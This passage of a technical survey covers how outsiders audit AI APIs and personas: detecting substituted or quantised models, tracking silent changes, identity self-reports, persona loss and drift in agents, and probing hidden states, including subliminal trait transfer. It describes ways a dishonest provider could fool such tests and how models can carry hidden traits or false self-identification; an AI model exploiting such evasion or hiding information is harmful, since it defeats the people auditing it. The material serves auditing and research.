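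In a second version of DiFR, the provider sends a compressed copy of its activations with each token. This version detected the 4-bit version of Qwen3 30B almost perfectly from two tokens, which shows that the text leaves out a lot of evidence about the computation. But the method needs the provider's cooperation, and it can't show that the text came from the model's normal sampling, because a provider could write any text and then compute genuine activations for it.

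Few outsiders can use the seeded version today because it requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose how its software turns the seed into noise. Testing at temperature zero needs no seed because there is no noise, but a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only for those requests.

### Detecting silent changes

The rank-based test and DiFR both need the model's weights, so neither can check a closed model such as Claude. An outsider can still compare a closed model's replies with earlier ones to test whether the model has changed.

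In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) test whether the model behind an API has changed. They send the prompt "x", request one output token and record the logprobs of the most likely tokens. These logprobs vary slightly between requests because of numerical noise, so the researchers average each token's logprob over several requests. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the old and new averages, averaged over tokens, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

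On 290 altered copies of five open models, many with very small changes, the method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning but did poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They used a strict threshold for reporting a change, but no provider confirmed any, so it is unknown how many of the 37 were real.

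The main obstacle is access to logprobs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned any. Their method uses only the output text. They look for border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. If a small change to the model moves the gap between the two logits from 0 to 0.05, the favoured token's probability rises from 0.50 to only 0.51 at a temperature of 1, but to 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01.

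The method finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. In theory, exact ties for the most likely token should almost never happen, but rounding makes them common. The method then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline, and later checks sample five prompts three times each. On altered copies of nine open models, it achieved an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero achieved 0.61 at the same cost.

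A trial on 53 commercial endpoints detected lasting changes in eight within 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the provider redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

This method won't work everywhere either. It found border inputs for 78 percent of 131 endpoints, but these were all fairly cheap services. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra don't let users lower the temperature, which removes the source of the method's sensitivity. For such models, an outsider has to compare larger samples of text.

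The table compares the five methods.

| Method | Needed from the API | Needed for comparison | Detects | Weak on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Several replies per prompt | Samples from a reference | Other models, quantisation, watermarks, fine-tuning | 16-bit weights, close relatives |
| Rank-based test | One reply per prompt | The weights | 4-bit weights, fine-tuning, hidden jailbreak prompts | 8-bit weights |
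| DiFR | Text with a known seed, or at temperature zero | The weights and sampling code | Quantisation, wrong seeds, sampling bugs | Small temperature changes in some models |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs for one token | Earlier logprobs | Very small changes to the weights | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | One token at the lowest temperature | Earlier replies | Small changes to the weights | Fixed temperature, hidden reasoning |

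### Recognising a model by its style

An equality test can show that an API doesn't match the advertised model, but not which model it is running instead. To identify that model, researchers train classifiers on text from a set of known models. Such a classifier should give a model the same label after a small update, even though an equality test should detect the change.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier made by fine-tuning a text-embedding model on different models' replies to the same prompts. It distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This task is unusually hard because the four models are closely related. Accuracy in telling different models apart remained high when the prompts specified the length and format of the replies, which suggests that the classifier wasn't relying on layout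 alone.

Code has a recognisable style too. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a study by Bisztray et al. in which a classifier identified with 95.4 percent accuracy which of five models had written a program.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), language models identify which of a few dozen AI models wrote a text, so a specially trained classifier may no longer be necessary. The clues include one-line paragraphs in stories, missing serial commas in news articles, and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks.

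These accuracies apply to a fixed list of candidates. A classifier that must choose among five models will name one of them even when the text came from a sixth. A tester can also learn little from style about how a provider runs a model, and Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that such classifiers miss quantisation. If an API returned enough logprobs, a tester could also check whether they fit the advertised model's output matrix.

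### What a rejection means

If a test rejects the null hypothesis, the replies probably come from different distributions, but different weights are only one possible cause. A customer who compared the shop's assistant Ada with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had no system prompt should expect a rejection even if Ada used the same weights, because Ada's system prompt changes its replies.

Commercial audits have found several other causes. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. Three diverged from the reference more than an 8-bit copy did. Two of those three were using an older version of Llama's chat template (the formatting placed around each message) with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains much of the difference.

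Decoding settings can change a model's outputs as much as different weights can. In the 2024 audit, the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were as far from those of Meta's reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Perplexity's samples were noticeably less varied than the reference's, so a lower temperature or stricter truncation could explain the distance without a substituted model.

A missing space can make the MMD test reject a model. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test rejected it in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in only 19 percent. The service had removed the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every later character by one position, so the Hamming kernel found few matches. After they put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

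When an API's replies differ from the normal model's, a tester with the weights can narrow down the cause by comparing the replies with those from other setups. If they match a 4-bit copy, quantisation is a plausible explanation. The tester can check for an older template or a lower temperature in the same way. Several explanations may fit equally well, though, and a tester without the weights can try far fewer setups.

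### What a pass means

A pass shows only that the test found no difference on the prompts it used. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit, the Llama 3.1 8B endpoint at the provider Fireworks passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on coding problems and general instructions.

Providers can also make a pass more likely on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that mix replies from the genuine model with replies from a substitute, or that recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently. Before relying on a pass, a tester should run the same test on a known substitute, such as a 4-bit copy. If the test usually misses the substitute, a pass is very weak evidence that the API isn't using one.

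### Asking the model its name

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. The answer is weak evidence about the weights, because a model learns its name from training text and instructions and cannot inspect its own weights. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) uses the term "self-identification confusion" for cases in which a model names a different model when asked directly about its identity. *STEMMA* (2026) describes tests that used adversarial prompts to provoke such mistakes. Most of the models that named the wrong developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

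A modest amount of training can make a model misidentify itself almost every time. After role-play fine-tuning by Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as its character 98 percent of the time. Because a model can give a false name this consistently, repeating the question doesn't guard against a false answer. The 98 percent rate comes from deliberate training, so it doesn't show how often ordinary models get their names wrong.

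A dishonest reseller can defeat questions about identity with just a system prompt that tells a cheaper model to use the genuine model's name. Both models may then give that name equally often, in which case repeating the question won't tell them apart. Even an honest answer is too coarse for most audits because, as Zhu and colleagues note, questions about identity don't reveal a model's size, version or quantisation.

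## Testing which persona is answering

The name a model gives can be good evidence about its persona, because an instruction to be "Ada", for example, directly affects the answer. It is weak evidence about the model's weights. To test for a persona, a researcher keeps the weights fixed and compares replies from different contexts. Two 2026 studies did this with agents whose system prompts the researchers controlled.

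### An agent that lost its persona

Paul was a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord. A scheduler also sent it automated messages, called heartbeats, which it could answer with a fixed acknowledgement code. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user greeted Paul. The reply referred to Paul as someone else and claimed that the agent had no direct access to Discord. After the user objected, the conversation seemed to return to normal.

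In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, David Fraile Navarro first considered whether repeated heartbeats had caused the failure by gradually displacing the persona. But the failure never occurred in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

The cause was a software fault that left the persona out of the system prompt whenever a session was resumed, though the persona was included when the session started. In a test session, the system prompt had 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the second. The conversation history was intact, so the model could still read the messages it had written earlier as Paul.

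Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault. Each session received 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the user's original greeting. A reply counted as a failure if it contained the acknowledgement code, didn't recognise the Discord conversation or treated Paul as someone else. None of the 20 sessions failed when the system prompt contained the persona on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it contained the persona only on the first turn. The table breaks down those 40 sessions, ten per row.

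| Heartbeats | Any failure | Treated Paul as someone else | Replied only with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

One heartbeat was enough to cause a failure, and more heartbeats did not make failures more common. They only made the replies more articulate.

Losing the system prompt was not enough to make the agents treat Paul as someone else. None did so in 20 other sessions, where a conversation with a person that contained a lot about Paul replaced the heartbeats. The heartbeats were automated and also contained very little about Paul, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. Putting the persona back into the system prompt prevented the failure in all ten sessions that tested this.

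The software removed the acknowledgement code before displaying a reply, so a user would never have seen nine of the 37 failed replies. Another 19 would have reached the user without the code, which was the clearest sign that something had gone wrong.

#### Normal conversation under another name

The original greeting addressed Paul by name. In one follow-up, Fraile Navarro removed the name from the greeting in ten sessions that had lost the persona. All ten agents then conversed normally but identified themselves as Claude when asked "who am I talking to right now?" The name had therefore revealed the change of identity without causing it.

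The user's objection was also less effective than it had seemed, restoring normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. In a further experiment, Fraile Navarro put the identity question to 18 apparently recovered agents and to 17 controls that still had the persona in the system prompt. Under coding rules set in advance, none of the 18 identified as Paul, compared with 15 of the 17 controls.

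Those rules were hard to apply because many replies mentioned both identities. Depending on which of three AI coders applied them, between 6 and 17 of the controls counted as Paul. A stricter rule, which accepted only replies that didn't mention the underlying model, gave zero in both groups. Fraile Navarro then wrote a third set of rules, based on which identity the reply presented as the speaker:

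| Speaker | Example | Recovered agents | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, running on a named model | "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood" | 1 | 17 |
| Claude, with Paul as a label | "Claude 'Paul' is the bot name" | 4 | 0 |
| Claude, without accepting Paul | "I'm Claude" | 13 | 0 |

Under these rules, the three coders agreed on every reply, and 1 of 18 recovered agents still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 controls. This analysis is secondary because the rules were written after the coders had disagreed. The conclusion holds without it, since each coder's ratings under the original rules also separated the two groups.

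#### Represented and enacted identity

Fraile Navarro calls an identity represented when information about it is available to the model, and enacted when the model's "I" refers to it. After the fault, the conversation history still represented Paul, but the model usually enacted Claude. The same could happen to the shop's assistant if its system prompt disappeared halfway through a chat. The earlier messages signed "Ada" would still be in the context, but the next reply might come from the default assistant.

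"Represented" describes only the text in the context here, because the study didn't measure activations.

The answer to an identity question is also behaviour, and many different hidden states could make "Claude" the most likely name. The model might have learned the name in training or taken it from the remaining part of the system prompt, which belonged to the coding program Claude Code. Even so, the answers in this experiment were very good evidence of whether the system prompt contained the persona. The study tested only one model and one piece of software, so it is unknown whether the answers would be as informative with others.

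### Measuring a persona by its opening words

Coding a reply as "Paul" or "Claude" discards most of the information in it. By sampling repeatedly, a researcher can compare whole distributions of replies. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) did this with a research agent called Ada, unrelated to the shop's assistant of the same name. The agent's identity document, about 4,200 tokens long, describes its values and voice and includes six sample replies.

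Tanner sent seven probe prompts to Claude Sonnet, with the document as the system prompt and no identity instructions. Tanner drew 50 samples for each combination of prompt, condition and context length, at a temperature of 1.0. A later control experiment used 200 samples. Tanner looked at either the first token or the first ten tokens of each reply.

#### Jensen–Shannon distance and prefix entropy

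The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a distance between two distributions P and Q:

d(P, Q) = √JS(P, Q)

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose one assistant gives its name as "Ada" 80 percent of the time and "Assistant" 20 percent, and another does the reverse. M then gives each name 50 percent, both divergences from M are 0.193 nats, and the distance is 0.44.

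If P and Q have no answer in common, every answer is twice as probable under the distribution that produces it as under M. Both divergences are then ln 2, and the distance reaches its maximum of √(ln 2), about 0.833. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, JS is the average information that one reply gives a tester about which source produced it.

Prefix entropy measures how varied the openings are within one condition:

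H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies that begin with opening i. It is zero if every reply opens the same way, and ln 20, or 3.0 nats, if 20 openings are equally common.

#### What the distances described

Tanner first compared the replies to three prompts. One challenged the agent to prove it had an identity, another asked for a status update, and the third asked what persists between sessions. Every pair was at the maximum distance of 0.833, with or without the identity document. The replies never shared a ten-token opening, so the distances reflected the prompts rather than the persona.

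The estimated standard error of these distances was exactly zero, which makes them look more certain than they are. Tanner estimated it by resampling the replies already collected, and if no two of those replies share an opening, resampling cannot produce an overlap.

The document did make the openings much more varied. In 200 replies to the request for a status update, there were 55 distinct openings with the document and only one without it. In the samples of 50, the prefix entropy with the document was about 2.5 nats. But the only comparison was with no identity instructions. A document of the same length about a different character might have increased the variety just as much, so this result doesn't identify the persona.

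A more relevant measure is the distance between replies to the same prompt with and without the document. Tanner found distances from 0.276 to 0.833 across the seven prompts. The document had its largest effect where the model otherwise gave a stock reply, and Tanner suggests that safety training limited the effect elsewhere.

The smallest of these distances can't be right as reported. For the identity challenge, the first token was "I" in 78 percent of replies with the document and "This" in 94 percent of replies without it. Those two shares alone imply a distance of at least 0.55, twice the reported figure.

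Small samples also make distances look larger than they are. If two batches of k replies come from the same source and there are n possible openings, the expected divergence is roughly

JS ≈ (n − 1) / (4k)

With 20 openings and 50 replies per batch, this is 0.095, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.31 between two samples of the same persona. Tanner allows for a bias about twice as large and accepts that it matters for intermediate distances. A tester can measure the bias directly by splitting the replies from one condition in half and calculating the distance between the halves.

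#### A drift that came from the padding

Tanner also added up to about 280,000 tokens of neutral office prose to test whether the persona faded as the context grew. The fading seemed clear at first. In a short context, all 50 replies to the identity challenge opened with "I" when the system prompt contained the document, and all 50 opened with "This" when it didn't. At 155,000 tokens, replies with the document also opened with "This". At 280,000 tokens, the prefix entropy for the status update had fallen by 54 percent. Some of the distances between prompts also shrank slightly.

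The padding, however, was one repeated block of text. When Tanner replaced it with varied text, the distances between prompts stayed at their maximum up to 150,000 tokens. The apparent drift in those distances therefore came from the repetition, not the length of the context.

This doesn't show that the persona survived. The distances between prompts were also at their maximum without an identity document, so they would have stayed there even if the document had lost its effect. First tokens and prefix entropy are more sensitive to the persona, but Tanner has not yet repeated those measurements with varied text.

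### Drift in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* studies drift in the default assistant, with no assigned persona. Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents. They tested 23 models at 12 points in one session of 1,242 turns, asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

They asked each question again after meaningless filler text with the same length and the same pattern of turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored every reply from 0 to 3. A reply scored 3 if it kept to the usual manner of an assistant, for example by stating that it has no favourite programming language, and 0 if it simply named a favourite. The drift gap is

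Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session

On five questions about coding, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. On factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models that Ding and colleagues checked, so the session had not made the replies worse in general.

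Direct questions about identity revealed little of the change. In six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?", 0.61 for the coding questions, and 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?" With Paul, by contrast, the agent's name for itself changed while its conversation seemed normal. A tester who asked only one kind of question would have missed one of these two changes.

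A shuffled version of the session and real sessions on unrelated work caused about the same drift, so the drift was not specific to the session's history. For some models it appeared almost immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step.

The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 5, but averages from five judges from different companies ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed more on which models drifted more than on the size of the drift. In tests added in September 2026, the main judge found gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

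Ding and colleagues also found that small samples could reverse a result. At one point in the session, DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00 with five replies per condition, but 0.44 with 125.

Reminders can reverse the drift. A short exchange telling Claude Sonnet 5 it was an AI without preferences, followed by a formatting example, raised its average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges with the same structure but no mention of identity, such as one about converting units, still raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. A question that begins "As an AI assistant, ..." may therefore restore the persona it is supposed to test for.

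### Knowing an identity and using it

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tests whether agents use the identity information they have. Zhao and Zhao wrote 16 fictional identities, each with a name, a parent agent, a mission, a set of values and a way of addressing its human collaborator. The software loaded the identity at the start of every conversation, and the questions did not repeat it. Three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) each answered 32 questions per identity, for a total of 1,536 replies.

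When Zhao and Zhao asked agents directly for the parent agent's name, all 48 replies contained it. When they asked the agents to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from, only one of 48 replies contained the parent's name. Of these self-descriptions, 14 contained the agent's own full name and 39 contained a label for the software it ran on.

The wording of the request explains much of the difference. In a follow-up with eight identities, Zhao and Zhao asked for the same four sentences but named the facts they wanted. Replies containing all three of the agent's name, its parent's name and the collaborator's form of address rose from none to seven. In another follow-up, they kept the original question and replaced the software's label in the startup text. The agent's full name then appeared in seven of eight self-descriptions instead of one, but the parent was still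 missing from all of them. An identity missing from an open self-description may therefore still be in the context.

Some of the questions tested decisions. Zhao and Zhao gave two agents with opposing values the same choice, and counted the pair as a success only if each chose according to its own values. This prevents a persona from getting credit for a choice the model would have made anyway. On eight of the identities, Sol succeeded in 96 percent of these comparisons, Luna in 79 percent and Terra in 36 percent. Zhao and Zhao call this enactment, using the word more broadly than Fraile Navarro does, because an agent can call itself by the right name and still decide like the default assistant.

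The study collected only one reply per condition, and its software set no temperature or seed, so it can't separate differences between identities from sampling noise. The judges disagreed here too. Claude Opus 5 scored the same 768 replies an average of 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra did, and the two gave the same grade to only 48 percent of them. The counts of names don't depend on the judges, because they come from a simple text search.

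### A test protocol

These studies suggest a protocol for testers who can write the model's system prompts, such as the shop or its auditor.

1. Use one dated version of the model with the same settings throughout, and alternate between conditions so that a silent update would affect all of them.

2. Prepare four reference conditions. The first has the persona in the system prompt on every turn, and the second has no persona. The third has a different persona of similar length, to rule out effects that any identity document would have. The fourth has the persona only in the conversation history, as Paul did after the fault.

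3. Give every condition a history of the same length and structure. Any padding should be varied text, and some of it should come from real conversations, because filler and real work can affect a model differently.

4. Ask each question in its own copy of the conversation, without reminding the model who it is.

5. Include a greeting that doesn't use the persona's name, an open identity question such as "Who am I talking to right now?", questions about facts in the identity document, decisions on which the two personas should differ, and factual questions that should get the same answer in every condition.

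6. Write the scoring rules before collecting replies, with a category for replies that mention two identities. Hide the condition from the scorers, use judges from at least two companies, and rely on text searches where they are possible.

7. Repeat the test in many separate conversations. Fifty replies from copies of one conversation give a good estimate for that conversation, but it still counts as only one case.

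The number of answers needed depends on how different the references are. If agents with the persona call themselves Ada 95 percent of the time and agents without it 5 percent, a single answer gives evidence of 19 to 1. If the rates are 60 and 40 percent, reaching 20 to 1 takes about 37 answers on average.

Distances can then show which reference an unknown conversation resembles. Suppose 100 copies of the conversation give the name "Ada" 80 times and "Assistant" 20 times. The reference with the persona gave 87 and 13, and the one without it gave 5 and 95. The conversation is 0.07 from the first reference and 0.58 from the second. Two batches of 100 from the same source would typically be about 0.05 apart, so the conversation is close to the reference with the persona.

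Different kinds of question can point to different conclusions, and the combination is often more informative than any one of them.

| Name given | Facts about the persona | Decisions | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Correct | Ada's | The model is using the persona |
| Ada | Correct | Default | The model has adopted the name but little else |
| Default | Correct | Default | The persona is in the context, but the model isn't speaking from it |
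| Default | Wrong or missing | Default | There is no sign of the persona in the context |

A customer of the shop can run only part of this test. The customer can't build the reference conditions without Ada's system prompt, and most chat windows don't let users duplicate a conversation. The customer can still ask the same questions at the start of several new chats and late in several long ones, and look for a consistent difference. Even a clear difference might not mean the persona has changed, since it could come from, for example, an instruction to reveal the underlying model's name if a customer asks more than once.

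## Comparing output-based inferences with the model's internals

The persona tests in the previous section compared outputs with other outputs, so they can show that a conversation resembles one with Ada's system prompt, but not what the activations were during it. With an open-weight model, a researcher can make an inference from the text and then read the activations to check it.

### Calibrating a method on an open model

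Suppose an auditor has a method that reads an assistant's replies and estimates how far the assistant has moved from its default persona. To calibrate the method, the auditor needs to compare its estimates with an internal quantity, such as the projection onto the Assistant Axis. The auditor should choose the layer and direction before seeing the estimates. Otherwise, the auditor could easily pick whichever layer happens to agree with them.

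The auditor then runs Llama 3.1 8B with, say, 40 personas and 50 questions, and records the replies and activations from the same runs. The method should receive only what the closed model's API would return, so if that API hides reasoning and fixes the temperature, the calibration should too.

Next, the auditor fits a conversion from estimates to projections on 30 of the personas and 35 of the questions, and tests it on the other ten personas with the other 15 questions. The auditor holds out personas as well as questions because, if Ada were in both sets, the method could learn that Ada often mentions kettles and then fail on a new persona. The ten held-out personas count as only ten cases, however many replies each one gives.

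One measure of agreement is

R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the measured projection, x̂ is the method's estimate and x̄ is the average projection. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the method did no better than guessing the average every time. On new personas, R² can be negative.

Noise in either the output-based estimates or the activation measurements limits how strongly the two can correlate. Suppose estimates from fresh replies correlate at 0.7 with the original estimates, and repeated activation measurements correlate at 0.9 with each other. The correlation between the two measures should then be at most about √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.79, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would be about three-quarters of the maximum.

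The method can also give no answer when the evidence is weak. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of a prompt to predict what the model would go on to do. On a validation set, they found the lowest confidence level above which at least 90 percent of predictions were correct, and afterwards used only predictions above that level. When the probes predicted refusals, their predictions passed the threshold for 83 percent of a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. On one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, only about 15 percent of predictions passed. An API user could set a threshold in the same way, although they would be inferring the model's internal state from its outputs rather than predicting its outputs from its internal state.

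#### What must hold for a closed model

The threshold remains valid only if the new cases are exchangeable with the validation cases, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Replies from another model don't meet this condition. Even on the same model, the accuracy of Ashok and May's confident predictions fell as low as 84 percent on a task about output format.

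To apply the calibration to a closed model, the auditor has to assume that the model contains something corresponding to the projection and that it affects the replies in much the same way. The prompts, sampling settings and filtering also have to be similar. From outside, the auditor can check some of the settings but can't look for the projection.

The auditor can still test how well the calibration transfers between open models, for example by fitting it on Llama and Qwen and testing it on Gemma. If it fails on Gemma, the auditor has little reason to trust it on Claude. Success on Gemma would strengthen the case for using it on Claude but wouldn't be conclusive, because Claude may differ from these open models more than they differ from each other.

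### Knowledge that the outputs do not show

Factual questions suit this comparison because researchers can check the answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the factual knowledge that three open models express with the knowledge that can be read from their activations. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and scored each one. They defined knowledge, K, as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

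Three of the scores depended only on output probabilities. The first was the probability of generating the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. The third was the probability of "True" when the model was shown the answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state for the question and answer together.

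The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
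| BMW engines | near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | near 0 | near 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On about 1,700 questions, the probe gave a higher K than any of the output scores for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The gap averaged 40 percent of the best output score, but it ranged from 14 percent for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent for Gemma, so a correction factor from one of these two models would have been badly wrong for the other.

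Gekhman and colleagues also drew 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. For 9 percent of the questions, the correct answer never appeared, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. If an answer is missing from 1,000 samples, its probability is likely below 0.3 percent, so an outsider could sample for a long time without learning that the answer can be identified as correct from the model's hidden state.

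Showing the model a candidate answer works better than waiting for it to produce one. The probability the model assigned to "True" was the best output score in every comparison, and it ranked "Volvo Buses" joint first. Someone testing for a persona could likewise ask the model about each of several candidates, although a leading question can change the hidden state.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the activation probe on labelled answers but used the output scores as they were, so the 40 percent gap is not a limit on what outputs can reveal. QueRE, which trains a classifier on outputs, might have closed part of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question and no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

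### Ratings, choices and projections

An inferred persona can't be checked against a correct answer. When Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5 7B play games, the ratings of its replies sometimes didn't match its choices, so each kind of output needs its own calibration.

In one game, Qwen had cost another player $100 and could offer compensation. The strongest steering towards altruism tripled the altruism rating but raised the offer by only about 50%. An auditor who calibrated the method on ratings would therefore misjudge the hidden state if they applied the same conversion to offers.

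The relationship can also change direction. In two other games, steering towards altruism made Qwen's offers more generous, but so did strong steering away from it, so a generous offer could come from either end of the scale. Replies became less coherent at those strengths, and a persona set by a prompt may never put the model in such a state. The auditor could check this by measuring how far ordinary prompts move the projection.

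Asking a model what another player would do isn't a substitute for asking what it would do itself, because the two questions may measure different parts of the hidden state. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it predicted in others. Steering with the second vector changed the model's predictions about the other player more than steering with the first did.

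### Information the model does not use

An activation probe can find information that has little influence on the replies, or information that influences them without appearing in them. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained models to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. It then applied the logit lens, which multiplies an inner layer's vector by the output matrix W as if it were the final hidden state. When the secret word was "smile", its probability peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the word never appeared in the hints. A reader might still guess the word from the hints, because they depend on it.

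*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studies a case in which the replies hardly depend on the information. It uses 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and their answers to Pew Research Center surveys. For every pair of comparable groups, Robbani measured how much their survey answers differed and the cosine distance between Mistral 7B's activations on prompts describing the two groups. If the model arranges the groups faithfully, groups with similar opinions should have similar activations.

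Robbani repeated the comparison at 1,089 places in the network, including each of the 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism. With so many places to choose from, the best one will show a fairly high correlation by chance. Randomly shuffling the groups produced best correlations as high as 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani therefore chose the best head on some prompts or groups and tested it on others, which still gave correlations as high as 0.63.

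Mistral's answers barely reflected this arrangement. When Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt, the predicted survey answers moved towards those of the new group by about 0.004 on average, compared with a total prediction error of about 0.37. An instruction-tuned version was only slightly more responsive. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the model hardly distinguishes these groups.

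To find where identity affects the answers, Robbani copied the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer from one group's prompt into another's. This had the clearest effect for groups defined by race and political ideology, whose internal arrangement was among the least faithful. For the most faithfully arranged groups, no effect remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

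If steering an internal quantity doesn't change the model's replies, that quantity is a poor target for any method that uses only those replies. An auditor who doesn't check for this during calibration could blame the output-based method for missing something that the text never contained.

The internal map is less detailed than the correlation of 0.63 suggests, and is accurate only over hundreds of questions together. A probe on one attention head came 21 to 31 percent closer to the real survey results than Mistral's answers did, but it was poor at predicting which groups would agree most with a particular statement. Predicting the average of the other groups' answers worked better than the probe.

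Robbani found a similar arrangement in Qwen3 8B, but the most generally useful head was in layer 33 instead of layer 11. The copying experiment has used only Mistral, so it isn't known whether other models also leave the information unused.

### Traces in the text that readers do not notice

Text can also contain information about the hidden state that no reader would notice. Cloud et al. (2025) reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure and repeat it on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

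Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves cats. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, so the numbers must have carried some information about the teacher's system prompt.

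Recovering this information depends on having the right model. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) notes that Cloud et al. found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model. So an outsider couldn't recover the information by training a copy of Llama on Claude's replies.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile even with a shared base model. When they used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, a preference for wolves transferred to Qwen 2.5 7B, and the share of replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent. When they removed the system prompt for the test, the share was never above 13.1 percent. When they used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9 percent.

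The effect also depended on the rank of the LoRA fine-tuning, which limits how complex the changes to each weight matrix can be. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. Their title calls subliminal learning a LoRA artifact, but they could establish this only for open models. Cloud et al. also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

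An outsider could in principle train a copy of an open model on a shop assistant's replies and question the copy about its preferences. Any trait that appeared would be a clue to the hidden prompt, but finding none would reveal very little, because a different rank or system prompt might have given another result.

#### Feeding the text back through the model

Ardoin and colleagues recovered information about the hidden state without training a student. They ran two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and steered each with its own random vector at the middle layer. About 99.7 percent of each vector's entries were zero. They then passed the finished texts through the unsteered model, recorded its activations at the same layer and tried to identify which vector had influenced each text.

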